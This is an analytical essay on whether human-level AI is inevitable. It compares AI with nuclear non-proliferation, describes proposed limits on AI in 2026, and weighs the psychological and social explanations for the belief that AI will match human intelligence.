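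Nuclear weapons are the case that most resembles AI, since they give a country power over its rivals and might kill everyone. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or even 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Four countries had them at the time and nine have them now, so the spread he warned of was not inevitable. The Guardian reports that governments abandoned most of the roughly three dozen nuclear weapons programmes they had started, and that the world now has less than a fifth as many warheads as in 1986.

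Several things made this restraint possible. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let countries promise one another not to build the bomb, and inspectors checked on them. Enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make and hard to hide. The United States also promised to defend many of the countries that might otherwise have wanted a bomb, so those countries gave up less by not building one than it seems. Restraint failed where a government felt threatened enough to accept almost any hardship. North Korea, one of the poorest countries in the world, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

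Controls on advanced chips could limit AI much as controls on enriched uranium limit nuclear weapons, because only a handful of factories make the chips and a large data centre is hard to hide. But chips have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium, and a stolen model, unlike a stolen warhead, can be copied and run on any suitable computer. The more serious difference is that most of the countries that gave up the bomb were never ahead in the race for it, and the leaders kept theirs. A halt to AI would have to begin with the two leading countries.

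That makes the 1940s a closer parallel than the 1960s. The United States started its bomb project largely because it wrongly believed that Germany was ahead. Lovely quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who says that if the Americans hadn't built a bomb during the war, it isn't clear when, or possibly even whether, anybody would have. It is hard to accept that nobody would ever have built one, because the British and the Soviets had begun work of their own before the war ended. But it could plausibly have taken much longer, and a delay of ten or twenty years would have greatly changed the Cold War.

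There is no clear case of every capable country declining to build a technology with great military and economic value, so human-level AI would have to be the first. Nearly every country has renounced biological weapons, which are militarily useful, but the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly ran an enormous programme for years. It could do so because the treaty had no inspectors. The lack of a precedent is a good reason to think a lasting halt unlikely, but it doesn't show that one is impossible, and a ten-year halt has much better precedents.

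### Limits proposed in 2026

In September 2026 two left-wing members of the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposed to outlaw superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. But Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Under that definition, the bill would prohibit the human-level AI that believers call inevitable.

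The bill also has an answer to Vinge, since it would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere else. It has not become law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the bill would still need President Donald Trump's signature. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. He seemed not to know that the word has a technical meaning, but he also said he wouldn't rein it in. The measures he has adopted are voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions a June executive order that lets developers share their models with the government before release.

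Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree on a single set of global standards for developing AI safely. When its foreign secretary described the plan to the UN Security Council, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global institutions, according to Business Standard's *For humanity's sake, please control the AI we created*. Even if Britain succeeds, companies could follow the standards and still build human-level AI.

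Trump's refusal is evidence that the United States won't stop soon, but it doesn't show that the country couldn't, because another president could choose differently. Altman no longer talks as if there were nothing to decide. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council that the industry must not take too much risk "just because the benefits are too great and important to slow down". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised at the same meeting to slow down as much as safety required. In MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders's office complains that companies have made such promises before and done nothing meaningful to back them up.

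The day after the Security Council met, Trump received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the White House. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. If both governments mean it, they are in something like Conitzer's Stag Hunt, where each would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would. To be that confident, they would need a way to check on each other's data centres, as inspectors check on uranium, and they have not agreed on one.

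## Habits of thought that make the belief feel obvious

Many people who are sure that computers will match human intelligence have never heard of Deutsch's principle, METR's chart or Vinge's race. Critics think a few habits of thought make the belief feel obvious to these people. Psychologists have measured some of these habits in experiments, while others are only plausible guesses. Some habits also push people towards thinking that machines will never match us.

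### Mitchell's four fallacies

AI has gone through several cycles of confident predictions followed by disappointment. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that this is partly due to four fallacies that mislead experts as well as the public.

One habit is to treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. IBM, for example, called its quiz-playing program Watson "a first step into cognitive systems". Mitchell repeats the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's joke that this is like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. Watson came nowhere near general intelligence. But Mitchell also objected to calling GPT-3 a step towards it, and that description looks much more accurate now that OpenAI has developed the same kind of model into systems that hold conversations and prove theorems.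 Some narrow successes are first steps, but it is hard to tell which ones at the time.

People also assume that what is easy for us is easy for machines. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Moravec had pointed out decades earlier that the reverse is often true, since computers played draughts well long before they could see or move as well as a one-year-old. Mitchell listed conversation and walking down a crowded pavement among the things that are easy for us and very hard for machines. Machines have since learned to converse, but they have made much less progress with crowded pavements. She also cited the self-driving cars that companies had promised for 2020. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but they arrived late.

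The third fallacy is what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called a "wishful mnemonic" in 1976. A programmer who names the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND may persuade himself that it understands. McDermott suggested naming it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still thought it understood. Mitchell's examples include an IBM executive's remark that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and tests with names like "reading comprehension", which led to headlines saying computers read better than people. "Read" is less misleading now that models can answer detailed questions about a long contract. "Learn" can still mislead, because Astra doesn't carry what it learns in one session into the next.

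Finally, Mitchell thinks it is a mistake to assume that intelligence is all in the brain. Her example is a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machines would understand documents as people do once these networks had about as many connections as a brain. She replies, much as Dreyfus did, that human thought depends on bodies and emotions. But models without bodies now handle documents very well, which makes her example less convincing.

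Mitchell's evidence is a collection of quotations, which show that prominent people talk this way but not that it made them overconfident. Ng may simply have been impressed by how quickly machines were learning to recognise photographs.

### One ladder

People often imagine intelligence as a ladder, with insects near the bottom, chimpanzees higher up and humans above them. This makes the belief seem almost self-evident, because a machine that keeps climbing must at some point pass the human rung.

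In a 2017 essay, Kevin Kelly argued that no such ladder exists. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and nobody knows how to put a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus in order of intelligence. He expects AI to develop as physical machines did. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut anybody, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

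Riemer and Peter (2026) similarly argue in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* that it makes no sense to ask whether AI or a human is more intelligent, because AI outperforms nearly everyone at drafting a contract but fails at things any child can do.

The usual reply is that abilities go together. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and a century of testing has confirmed the pattern. Something similar is true of AI models. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single score, which would be of very little use if results on different tests were unrelated. Part of the reason they are related is that newer models have had more computing power and more training, so most of their scores rise together.

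A single ladder of intelligence works reasonably well for comparing people with each other, or models with each other, but much less well for comparing people with models. A person as good at mathematics as Astra could surely learn to manage most office workflows, but Astra fails at many of them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to go on combining superhuman abilities with surprising failures. They accept that skill at IQ-test puzzles may go along with wider abilities in humans, but they see no reason to expect the same of a machine. They add that combining many abilities into one score requires deciding how much each counts, and that equally sensible weights could give a very different score.

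The belief could still be true if intelligence isn't a single scale, because a machine could reach an educated adult's level at each intellectual task separately. Without a single scale, though, we can infer less from progress so far. A machine that had nearly caught up on a single scale would soon catch up completely, but if intelligence is many abilities, a machine could pass us at ninety-nine tasks and be stuck on the hundredth for decades.

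### What people infer from a hard problem

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Markelle Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested whether people think of AI this way. They had 203 Americans answer sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and guess how another person or an AI system had done on the same questions. People who got no feedback guessed that the AI had scored 3 points more than they had, and that another person had scored 0.8 points more. They also expected the AI's results to vary less from topic to topic. Among participants who saw the real scores after every set, those paired with a high scorer still rated the AI about 0.6 points above a person after 16 sets, although the researchers had matched the two on performance.

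In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82 percent right and people got 67 percent, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the others. Dreyfuss and Raux then paid other people to predict who would get which problems right. These participants expected ChatGPT to struggle with the problems that people find hard, though only about half as strongly as they expected it of a person. They also revised their opinion of ChatGPT more when it solved a hard problem or failed an easy one.

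In another experiment, by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and found out each time whether their choice had succeeded. People got 78 percent of the easy problems right and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI got 66 percent of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. But among participants who saw an AI with a name, whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them, 34 percent ended up giving it every problem. When the same AI was presented as a "black box", only 15 percent did. This supports McDermott's warning about names, although the 117 participants were choosing who should do school mathematics, not predicting the future of AI.

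The same habit can make people underrate AI. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a generally accurate parenting chatbot. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install it is useless, but a person might make that mistake. A list of the best baby foods is equally useless and much stranger. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39 percent wanted a link to the chatbot afterwards, compared with 49 percent of those who saw the more human ones. So someone who judges machines as if they were people may hear about Navier–Stokes and think that AI can do anything, then see it miscount the letters in "strawberry" and think that it is a fraud.

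People don't picture intelligence as a single scale. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people generalise from what a model gets right or wrong. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, people in that study drew conclusions about a model's ability in physics from its answers in mathematics, but not about its ability in literature.

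### A mind behind the words

In the 1960s the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that could hold a typed conversation. It looked for key words in what the user typed and rearranged the sentence according to fixed rules (Weizenbaum, 1966, *ELIZA*). When a woman told a version scripted to imitate a psychotherapist that her boyfriend had made her come there, it replied, "Your boyfriend made you come here." Some users were very hard to convince that they weren't talking to a human (Smithsonian magazine, *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*).

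In a famous story, Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him write the program ELIZA for months, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign that even brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". This is weak evidence, because someone might also want privacy to write in a diary without believing that the diary understands her. In *Weizenbaum's secretary*, Berry and Ciston (2024) compared the published ELIZA conversation with versions in MIT's archives and found that somebody had tidied it up before publication. They think the woman in it, who may not be the secretary, could be a composite of several users.

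Douglas Hofstadter later described the "ELIZA effect" as people's tendency to see far more understanding in strings of symbols than is warranted. *LLMorphism* (2026) gives a plausible explanation. For nearly all of history, only people produced fluent, responsive language, so it made sense to assume there was a mind behind the words. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the result "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds, and suggests that knowing you are talking to a computer may not be enough to prevent it.

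Studies have found that people do this with current chatbots, but in moderation. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 in which 410 American adults rated ChatGPT's consciousness from 1 to 100. Fifty-seven percent gave it more than the minimum, but the median rating was only 6. On average, they rated its abilities related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, at 59, and its capacity for feelings such as hope or guilt at 12. They were more likely to take its advice if they thought it intelligent, but not if they thought it conscious.

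The way a chatbot is presented also affects how much of a mind people see in it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), 470 people watched short videos that portrayed chatbots as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion version credited chatbots with more mental abilities of many kinds. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes a small Korean study in which a chatbot seemed more conscious when it reflected on itself and expressed emotion, and less conscious when it displayed knowledge. Technical training doesn't always prevent people from seeing a mind in a chatbot. In 2022 a Google engineer announced that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, which Google denied.

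Riemer and Peter think this illusion makes it easy to believe that machines are catching up with us, and they call it "anthropomorphic seduction". It could well explain why someone thinks AI already matches people, but it doesn't explain as well the belief that AI inevitably will, which many people held when no machine could hold a conversation. Some of the intelligence people see in chatbots is also real. ELIZA could only hand back what its users typed, whereas today's models can do much of the work people credit them with.

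### The brain as a computer

People say they are "processing" bad news or that a habit is "hard-wired". If they think of the brain as hardware and the mind as its software, running a mind on a different machine sounds no stranger than moving a spreadsheet to a new laptop.

*Mind as Computer*, a 1996 paper by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleague Daniel Goldstein, traces the history of this metaphor. In the eighteenth century, many philosophers thought of reasoning as a kind of calculation, and skill at calculating was a mark of a fine mind. Then, in the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the production of large mathematical tables by splitting the work into steps so simple that most of his staff only had to add and subtract. Calculation became unskilled work and no longer seemed a good model of intelligence. When Newell and Simon proposed in the 1950s that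 the mind works like a computer program, most psychologists resisted. According to the paper, they accepted the idea after computers became ordinary equipment in their laboratories.

Gigerenzer calls this pattern "tools to theories". Scientists get ideas about how the mind works from their tools, and other scientists accept those ideas more readily once they use the same tools every day. In his other main example, psychologists adopted statistical tests in the 1940s and 1950s and soon began to describe the mind as a statistician that tests hypotheses.

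Nobody can rerun this history without computers in the laboratories, so it remains a plausible story supported by a couple of good cases. The metaphor may also have spread because it helped psychologists explain memory and attention. Turing had based his imaginary machine on a human clerk, and psychologists later used it to explain how people think. Something similar may be happening with chatbots, because *LLMorphism* is about people who come to see themselves as language models.

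Computers can simulate things that aren't computers, such as storms, so the argument from the brain doesn't depend on the metaphor of the brain as a computer. But the metaphor makes the premise that a computer could simulate a brain so familiar that people don't notice it is a premise. It may also make them forget to ask whether anyone will build the machine. In *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier complains that a rich and influential subculture has long promoted two ideas together, that certain algorithms are equivalent to people and that smarter machines are inevitable. He offers no data on whether people who accept one are more likely to accept the other.

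### Growth that outruns intuition

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published experiments in which they showed people an invented pollution index that went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 in successive years, and asked them to estimate a later value by intuition. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so after four more years the index would be about 8,000. Ninety percent of participants gave less than half the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

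The follow-up paper *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* describes the error with a formula. If a series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as if the factor were e^(βb), with β usually below 0.2. In the pollution example b is 1, so someone with a β of 0.2 would expect growth of about 22 percent a year and a figure of about 330.

Misjudging exponential growth is the best established of these habits, but the size of the error depends on how the growth is described. *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) reports an experiment in which the error was much smaller when people were told how long a quantity takes to double instead of its growth rate. The trend in METR's chart is usually described by its doubling time, so the chart's readers may be less prone to the error than the public.

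If the same thing happens with AI, people will expect less progress than the trends imply. Nathan Meikle, a business professor, tested this in experiments. University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* reports that participants tended to underestimate AI's capabilities because of exponential growth bias. The bias would also help explain why Americans expect AI in 2036 to be hardly better than it is today.

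Some enthusiasts use the finding against skeptics. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs extrapolators* says people who keep underestimating AI have "exponential blindness" and cites as an example the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data. But Ge and colleagues thought growth might stop, which is different from misjudging exponential growth by intuition and is sometimes correct. Even in the pollution experiment, a participant could sensibly have doubted that a country would let its pollution rise more than fiftyfold in four years.

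### Souls and special humans

The psychologist Paul Bloom has argued that people are born dualists. In one experiment, children watched a puppet show in which an alligator ate a mouse. Many said that the dead mouse no longer needed food but still loved its mother. The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett and colleagues asked people in six societies similar questions, and reported in 2021 that most answers were not dualist. So dualism comes easily to some people, but it is probably not everyone's default view.

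Intuitive dualism could push people in either direction. It might lead someone to doubt that a computer could think, but someone who imagines the mind as separable from the body may also find it easier to imagine a mind in a computer. Mitchell makes a related point when she traces the idea of intelligence without a body partly to the belief in a non-physical mind.

The closest evidence is a survey about feelings, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), which questioned 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. The median member of the public gave a 25 percent chance that AI will never have subjective experience, meaning the capacity to perceive and feel, and the median researcher gave 10 percent. Most of the public also thought that AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books.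 Most researchers did not think so for any of the abilities listed. Many ordinary people who doubt that machines can feel, then, would also doubt that they can do certain jobs. That doesn't make them dualists, because a person can think that feelings are physical and still think that computers won't have them.

People may also want humans to be special. As evidence, critics of the sceptics point out that standards for machine intelligence change, as they did after Deep Blue won at chess. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested a version of this idea in 2023 and found that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human qualities, such as morality and personality, as more essential to being human. But Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects*, found that treating chatbots as humanlike also made mental qualities seem less uniquely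 human. Changing a standard isn't always a sign of wounded pride, either. People who stopped regarding chess as a test of general intelligence after Deep Blue's win were right to do so.

Meikle's experiments come closest to linking one of these habits to the belief, but they measured how capable people think AI is, not whether they think human-level AI is inevitable. Nobody seems to have measured the habits and the belief in the same people. A cheap survey could ask a few thousand people to continue a rising series, predict which problems a chatbot will solve, and rate how much of a mind it has, then ask separately whether human-level AI is possible, achievable, likely and impossible to prevent. If the critics are right, people who expect an AI that is good at mathematics to be good at everything should be more likely to say that nobody could prevent human-level AI. The sample would need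 to include AI researchers, since about half of them call AGI inevitable and most of these experiments tested members of the public.

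## Social explanations of the belief and whether they discredit it

Some critics think so many people consider human-level AI inevitable more because they picked up the belief from colleagues, newspapers, novels and companies with something to sell than because of any evidence. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the digital humanities lecturer James O'Sullivan argues that writers repeated the speculations of I. J. Good and others about self-improving machines so often that the predicted future began to look self-evident.

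Critics usually offer social explanations of the belief to discredit it. But such an explanation can be correct without discrediting the belief, so it matters both how good the evidence for it is and what would follow if it were right.

### Promises that attract money

A promise about a technology can change what people do long before the technology exists. The study of such promises is called the sociology of expectations, and Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, wrote an introduction to it. The process they describe works roughly like this:

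1. Somebody with authority promises that a technology is coming.
2. The promise attracts investors, researchers and officials.
3. Once they have committed money or a career, they have a reason to make the technology work and to repeat the promise.
4. The technology becomes more likely to arrive.

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, think promises matter most when a technology has no market yet and its backers must keep investment coming. Their example is clinical biotechnology, including gene therapy. Making Science Public's *Promises, promises, promises* (2017) quotes van Lente and colleagues, who call expectations "performative", meaning they help bring about what they describe. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton called the extreme case a self-fulfilling prophecy. His example was a sound bank that collapses because a rumour of its collapse makes depositors withdraw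 their money.

Moore's law is the standard example in technology of a self-fulfilling prediction. Intel couldn't keep to it alone, because it needed other companies to develop the materials and machinery. Moore and his associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national and then international roadmaps, which fixed the direction and pace of improvement (Lécuyer, *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, 2020). Suppliers who trusted the roadmaps had the next machines ready on time, so chipmakers could meet the prediction. Moore said he grew more relaxed about the name once the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

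The law also looks more accurate than it was, because people kept revising it in ways that made it easier to fulfil. Mollick (2006) traces the changes. Moore's 1965 forecast was based on a graph with only five points. It showed the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component, which he expected to reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time, expecting the slowdown by about 1980 because he thought a new kind of memory chip would soon use up the room for clever design. Those chips failed because natural background radiation disrupted them, and the slowdown came almost at once. By the early 1980s people were applying the law to memory chips and leaving out microprocessors, which would have fallen below the curve.

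Believers can reply that the trend began before people predicted it. The Technium describes a curve that projected a Moon landing about a third of a century earlier than enthusiasts such as Arthur C. Clarke expected, and discusses whether the curve was self-fulfilling or had revealed something deeper. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* presents both views of Moore's law. Kevin Kelly thinks it is inherent in the materials, so people can do little to speed it up or slow it down. David Brock, a historian of the chip industry, compares it to an act of Congress, which the leading companies and institutions passed because they needed to coordinate.

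Kelly's best evidence is Kurzweil's graph, which shows computing power per dollar already doubling in 1910, before anyone had made a prediction that could have driven the trend. But the Moon landing is a poor example for him. Astronauts landed in 1969 because President Kennedy and Congress had decided to pay for it, and the landings stopped in 1972 when the funding ended. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* attributes the law to hard work, ingenuity and market incentives, and denies that any of it was inevitable. The properties of silicon made the improvement possible, but people still had to organise and pay for it.

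Something similar is very probably happening with AI. Investors put money into the leading companies partly because they think AGI is near, and the companies spend that money trying to build it. But promising a result doesn't produce the ideas needed to achieve it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which was meant to produce general advances in AI but didn't meet its own goals.

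If promises of human-level AI do bring it about, the people who expected it will have been right, partly because they expected it. They will still have been wrong to call it inevitable, because it would not have happened if enough investors had stopped believing in it.

Vague promises survive better than precise ones. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) contrasts AGI with narrowly defined products like insulin, for which recovering from a failure is harder because everyone knows what the product was supposed to do. Promises about AGI are so hard to check that they can keep attracting money for decades. The paper is theoretical, but its argument fits the dispute of September 2026, when nobody could say what would have counted against the announcement that AGI had arrived. It fits less well with promises about particular abilities, such as proving hard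 theorems, which anyone could check and which came true.

### Two essays by chief executives

In the autumn of 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published an essay about the future of AI. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* has about a thousand words. Amodei's has about ten thousand and is called *Machines of Loving Grace*, like the later book chapter about predictions. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared them closely and found the same four rhetorical moves in both:

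- **Self-exemption.** The writer distances himself from prophets, then prophesies. Amodei says he dislikes it when AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He then predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.
- **Teleological naturalisation.** The writer makes AGI look like the natural next step in history. Altman goes from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age, and sums up decades of research in three words, "deep learning worked", without mentioning that companies had to bet money on it.
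- **Qualified acknowledgment.** The writer admits a risk and immediately outweighs it with good news. Altman concedes that jobs will change, then points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
- **Implicit indispensability.** Neither writer discusses competitors, revenue or investors, but both describe a future that seems to require companies like theirs.

Barkett argues that two rivals have every reason to sound different, so the pattern they share must come at least partly from their companies' position. A company that builds a powerful technology with little regulation needs the public to accept its authority, and a story about destiny helps it win that acceptance.

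The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from only two essays, and their writers are not independent. Amodei was one of OpenAI's research leaders before he left to found Anthropic, and his essay appeared a few weeks after Altman's. Barkett concedes that imitation or shared market pressures may explain part of the resemblance. Some of the moves are also ordinary in persuasive writing. Writers often admit a drawback and then explain why it isn't decisive, as Barkett does.

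The evidence that Amodei and Altman consider AGI inevitable is weaker still. Barkett quotes a passage to show that Amodei treats history as having a destination, but it is about democracy and the rule of law, not AGI, and Amodei qualifies it with "if not inevitably". He goes on to call AI an "opportunity". Altman writes that the path to the Intelligence Age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", which implies that people could fail to get there if they lacked the will. A believer could fairly say that both men predict AGI with great confidence, but that neither claims, in the lines Barkett quotes, that nobody could prevent it.

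Barkett also says that a close reading can't show whether audiences are persuaded. Researchers could test this by giving one group Altman's essay and another a version that describes the same progress as a series of expensive choices, then asking both groups whether AGI is inevitable.

### A disagreement about history

Fisher and Severini think that people who argue about the future of AI disagree less about the technology than about how history works. They sort them into four camps, according to whether they expect AI to transform society and how sure they are:

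| Camp | What its members think | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalists | AI will inevitably transform society | Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil |
| Weak transformationalists | It probably will | Nick Bostrom |
| Weak sceptics | Long-term forecasts are worth making, but enthusiasts use the wrong ones | Theodore Modis |
| Strong sceptics | Long-term forecasts are meaningless, or not worth the effort | The philosopher Margaret Boden |

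The disagreement between Kurzweil and Modis is good evidence that beliefs about AI depend on more than the facts. Kurzweil took many of the data in his 2005 book from Modis, so they reached opposite conclusions from much the same facts. Geoffrey Hinton has said that the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI is largely a matter of mood, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed".

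On this account, strong transformationalists have to be certain that machine intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history will go on much as before, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Fisher and Severini think that this certainty requires something closer to faith than to science. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each claim, and thinks the claims are independent, should be only 73 percent sure of all three. A believer can answer that exponential growth is unnecessary, since slower growth would also eventually produce computers that match human intelligence if the limit on technology is high enough.

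Fisher and Severini go too far in treating these as questions that science can't answer. Modis's view of history led him to predict a ceiling on internet use, but internet use exceeded it. Each camp makes some testable predictions, and people do change camps when those predictions fail. Fisher and Severini also classify authors by their published work rather than asking a sample of believers what they think about history, so nobody knows how many of the researchers who call AGI inevitable have any theory of history.

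Social explanations are more persuasive about technological determinism, the view that Eisikovits objects to. Altman wrote in 2021 of an "unstoppable" future. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, explains the growth of technology partly by demand, costs and the incentives of chief executives, but Fisher and Severini find that he ends up describing "technology" as a being with a fate of its own. Governments write in the same way. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, describes research by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who read policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found AI presented as inevitable in all four.

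Some academic papers also leave out human choices. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on whether AI could escape human control, and found that few discussed politics, infrastructure or the power of large companies. People who read only such papers could easily forget that building AI requires someone to pay for it.

Believing in determinism can make it look true. If officials think nobody can stop human-level AI, they won't try, and other people will then take their inaction as a sign that nobody can. A determinist's best answer is the argument from competition, which gives a reason why restraint would fail instead of assuming that it would.

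### Prophets and conspiracy theorists

Asked in a documentary about his life whether God exists, Kurzweil answered, "Not yet." He has called the Singularity our "destiny" and expects intelligence to spread from Earth and fill the universe. Understandably, some scholars see such beliefs as a religion.

The religion scholar Robert Geraci made the most careful comparison between this belief and religious prophecy in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt trapped in a corrupt world and expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one, in which the faithful would have perfect bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in Moravec and Kurzweil, except that evolution and engineering take God's place and the new bodies are machines. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* also compares the belief in AGI to end-times prophecy, with a faithful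 few welcoming an "automated messiah".

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, trace the pursuit of AGI to a set of overlapping movements. They call these movements the TESCREAL bundle, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, the movements hope to improve on human beings, spread through space or do the most good for people in the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that the ideology behind them draws more on eugenics than on science.

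The religious explanation may well describe some of the founders and funders of the leading companies, but it describes the average believer badly. In the London survey, hardly any of the researchers who called AGI inevitable were most worried about existential risk or alignment, which is odd if they are waiting for an apocalypse. Geraci studied influential authors, and Gebru and Torres studied movements, so neither account rests on a sample of the people who hold the belief. A believer can also point out that "machines will do every intellectual task by 2040" will turn out true or false regardless of its resemblance to religion, whereas a promise of salvation after death is much harder to check.

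The journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2025) compares the idea of AGI to a conspiracy theory in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*. He argues that both are vague enough to survive any disappointment. When a predicted date passes without AGI, believers choose a new one, and they tend to think they have seen a truth that others miss.

The comparison fits people who give neither a definition of AGI nor a date for it better than it fits people like Khoja, who gave both. Conspiracy theories also involve a secret plot, whereas AI companies say publicly that they are trying to build AGI. And conspiracy theorists seldom predict things successfully, but people who said in 2020 that bigger language models would soon be doing advanced mathematics were right. Heaven wrote before most of the results of 2026, but the complaint about vagueness has held up well.

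### Who gains

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) want people to ask who benefits from talk of AGI. They wrote their report, *Artificial Power*, for the AI Now Institute, which opposes the concentration of power in technology companies. Its chapter *The AGI Mythology* calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" and gives the example of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Schmidt dismissed the climate costs of data centres, arguing that people are too badly organised to solve climate change and that the best hope is to build an AI that can.

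AI companies gain from the belief in several ways. The prospect of AGI attracts investment for computing power that only a few of them can buy. It makes regulation look pointless, since another company will build AGI if this one doesn't. It lets software engineers pass for experts on medicine or education. The AI Now Institute thinks that even warnings about extinction help the industry, because they make its products sound immensely powerful. The companies have also been flexible about what they mean by AGI. One agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defines it as a system that can make $100 billion in profits.

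O'Sullivan thinks the familiar forecast of five to twenty years also helps the companies, because it justifies huge investments today and delays the time when they can be held to account. This explanation doesn't apply to forecasts that name 2027.

This account has good evidence for what the companies gain but much less for what anyone believes as a result. Butler, Good and Vinge all thought that machines would overtake people long before anyone could make serious money by saying so. The belief was also common among the London respondents, most of whom worked in universities or research organisations. O'Sullivan would answer that universities depend on industry funding too, and some do. But nobody has shown that researchers with such funding hold the belief more often than those without it, which a survey could easily check.

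Believers can also say that investors have an unusually strong reason to be right, because they lose money if they are wrong. This is true of people who invest their own money but less true of executives who spend other people's, and O'Sullivan expects the public to bear much of the cost if the promises fail.

### When an explanation counts against a belief

Even if all these accounts were right, human-level AI could still be on its way. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists suspected him of basing the idea on the Book of Genesis. In the 1960s astronomers found radiation left over from the hot early universe, which supported the idea of such a beginning regardless of why it had appealed to him.

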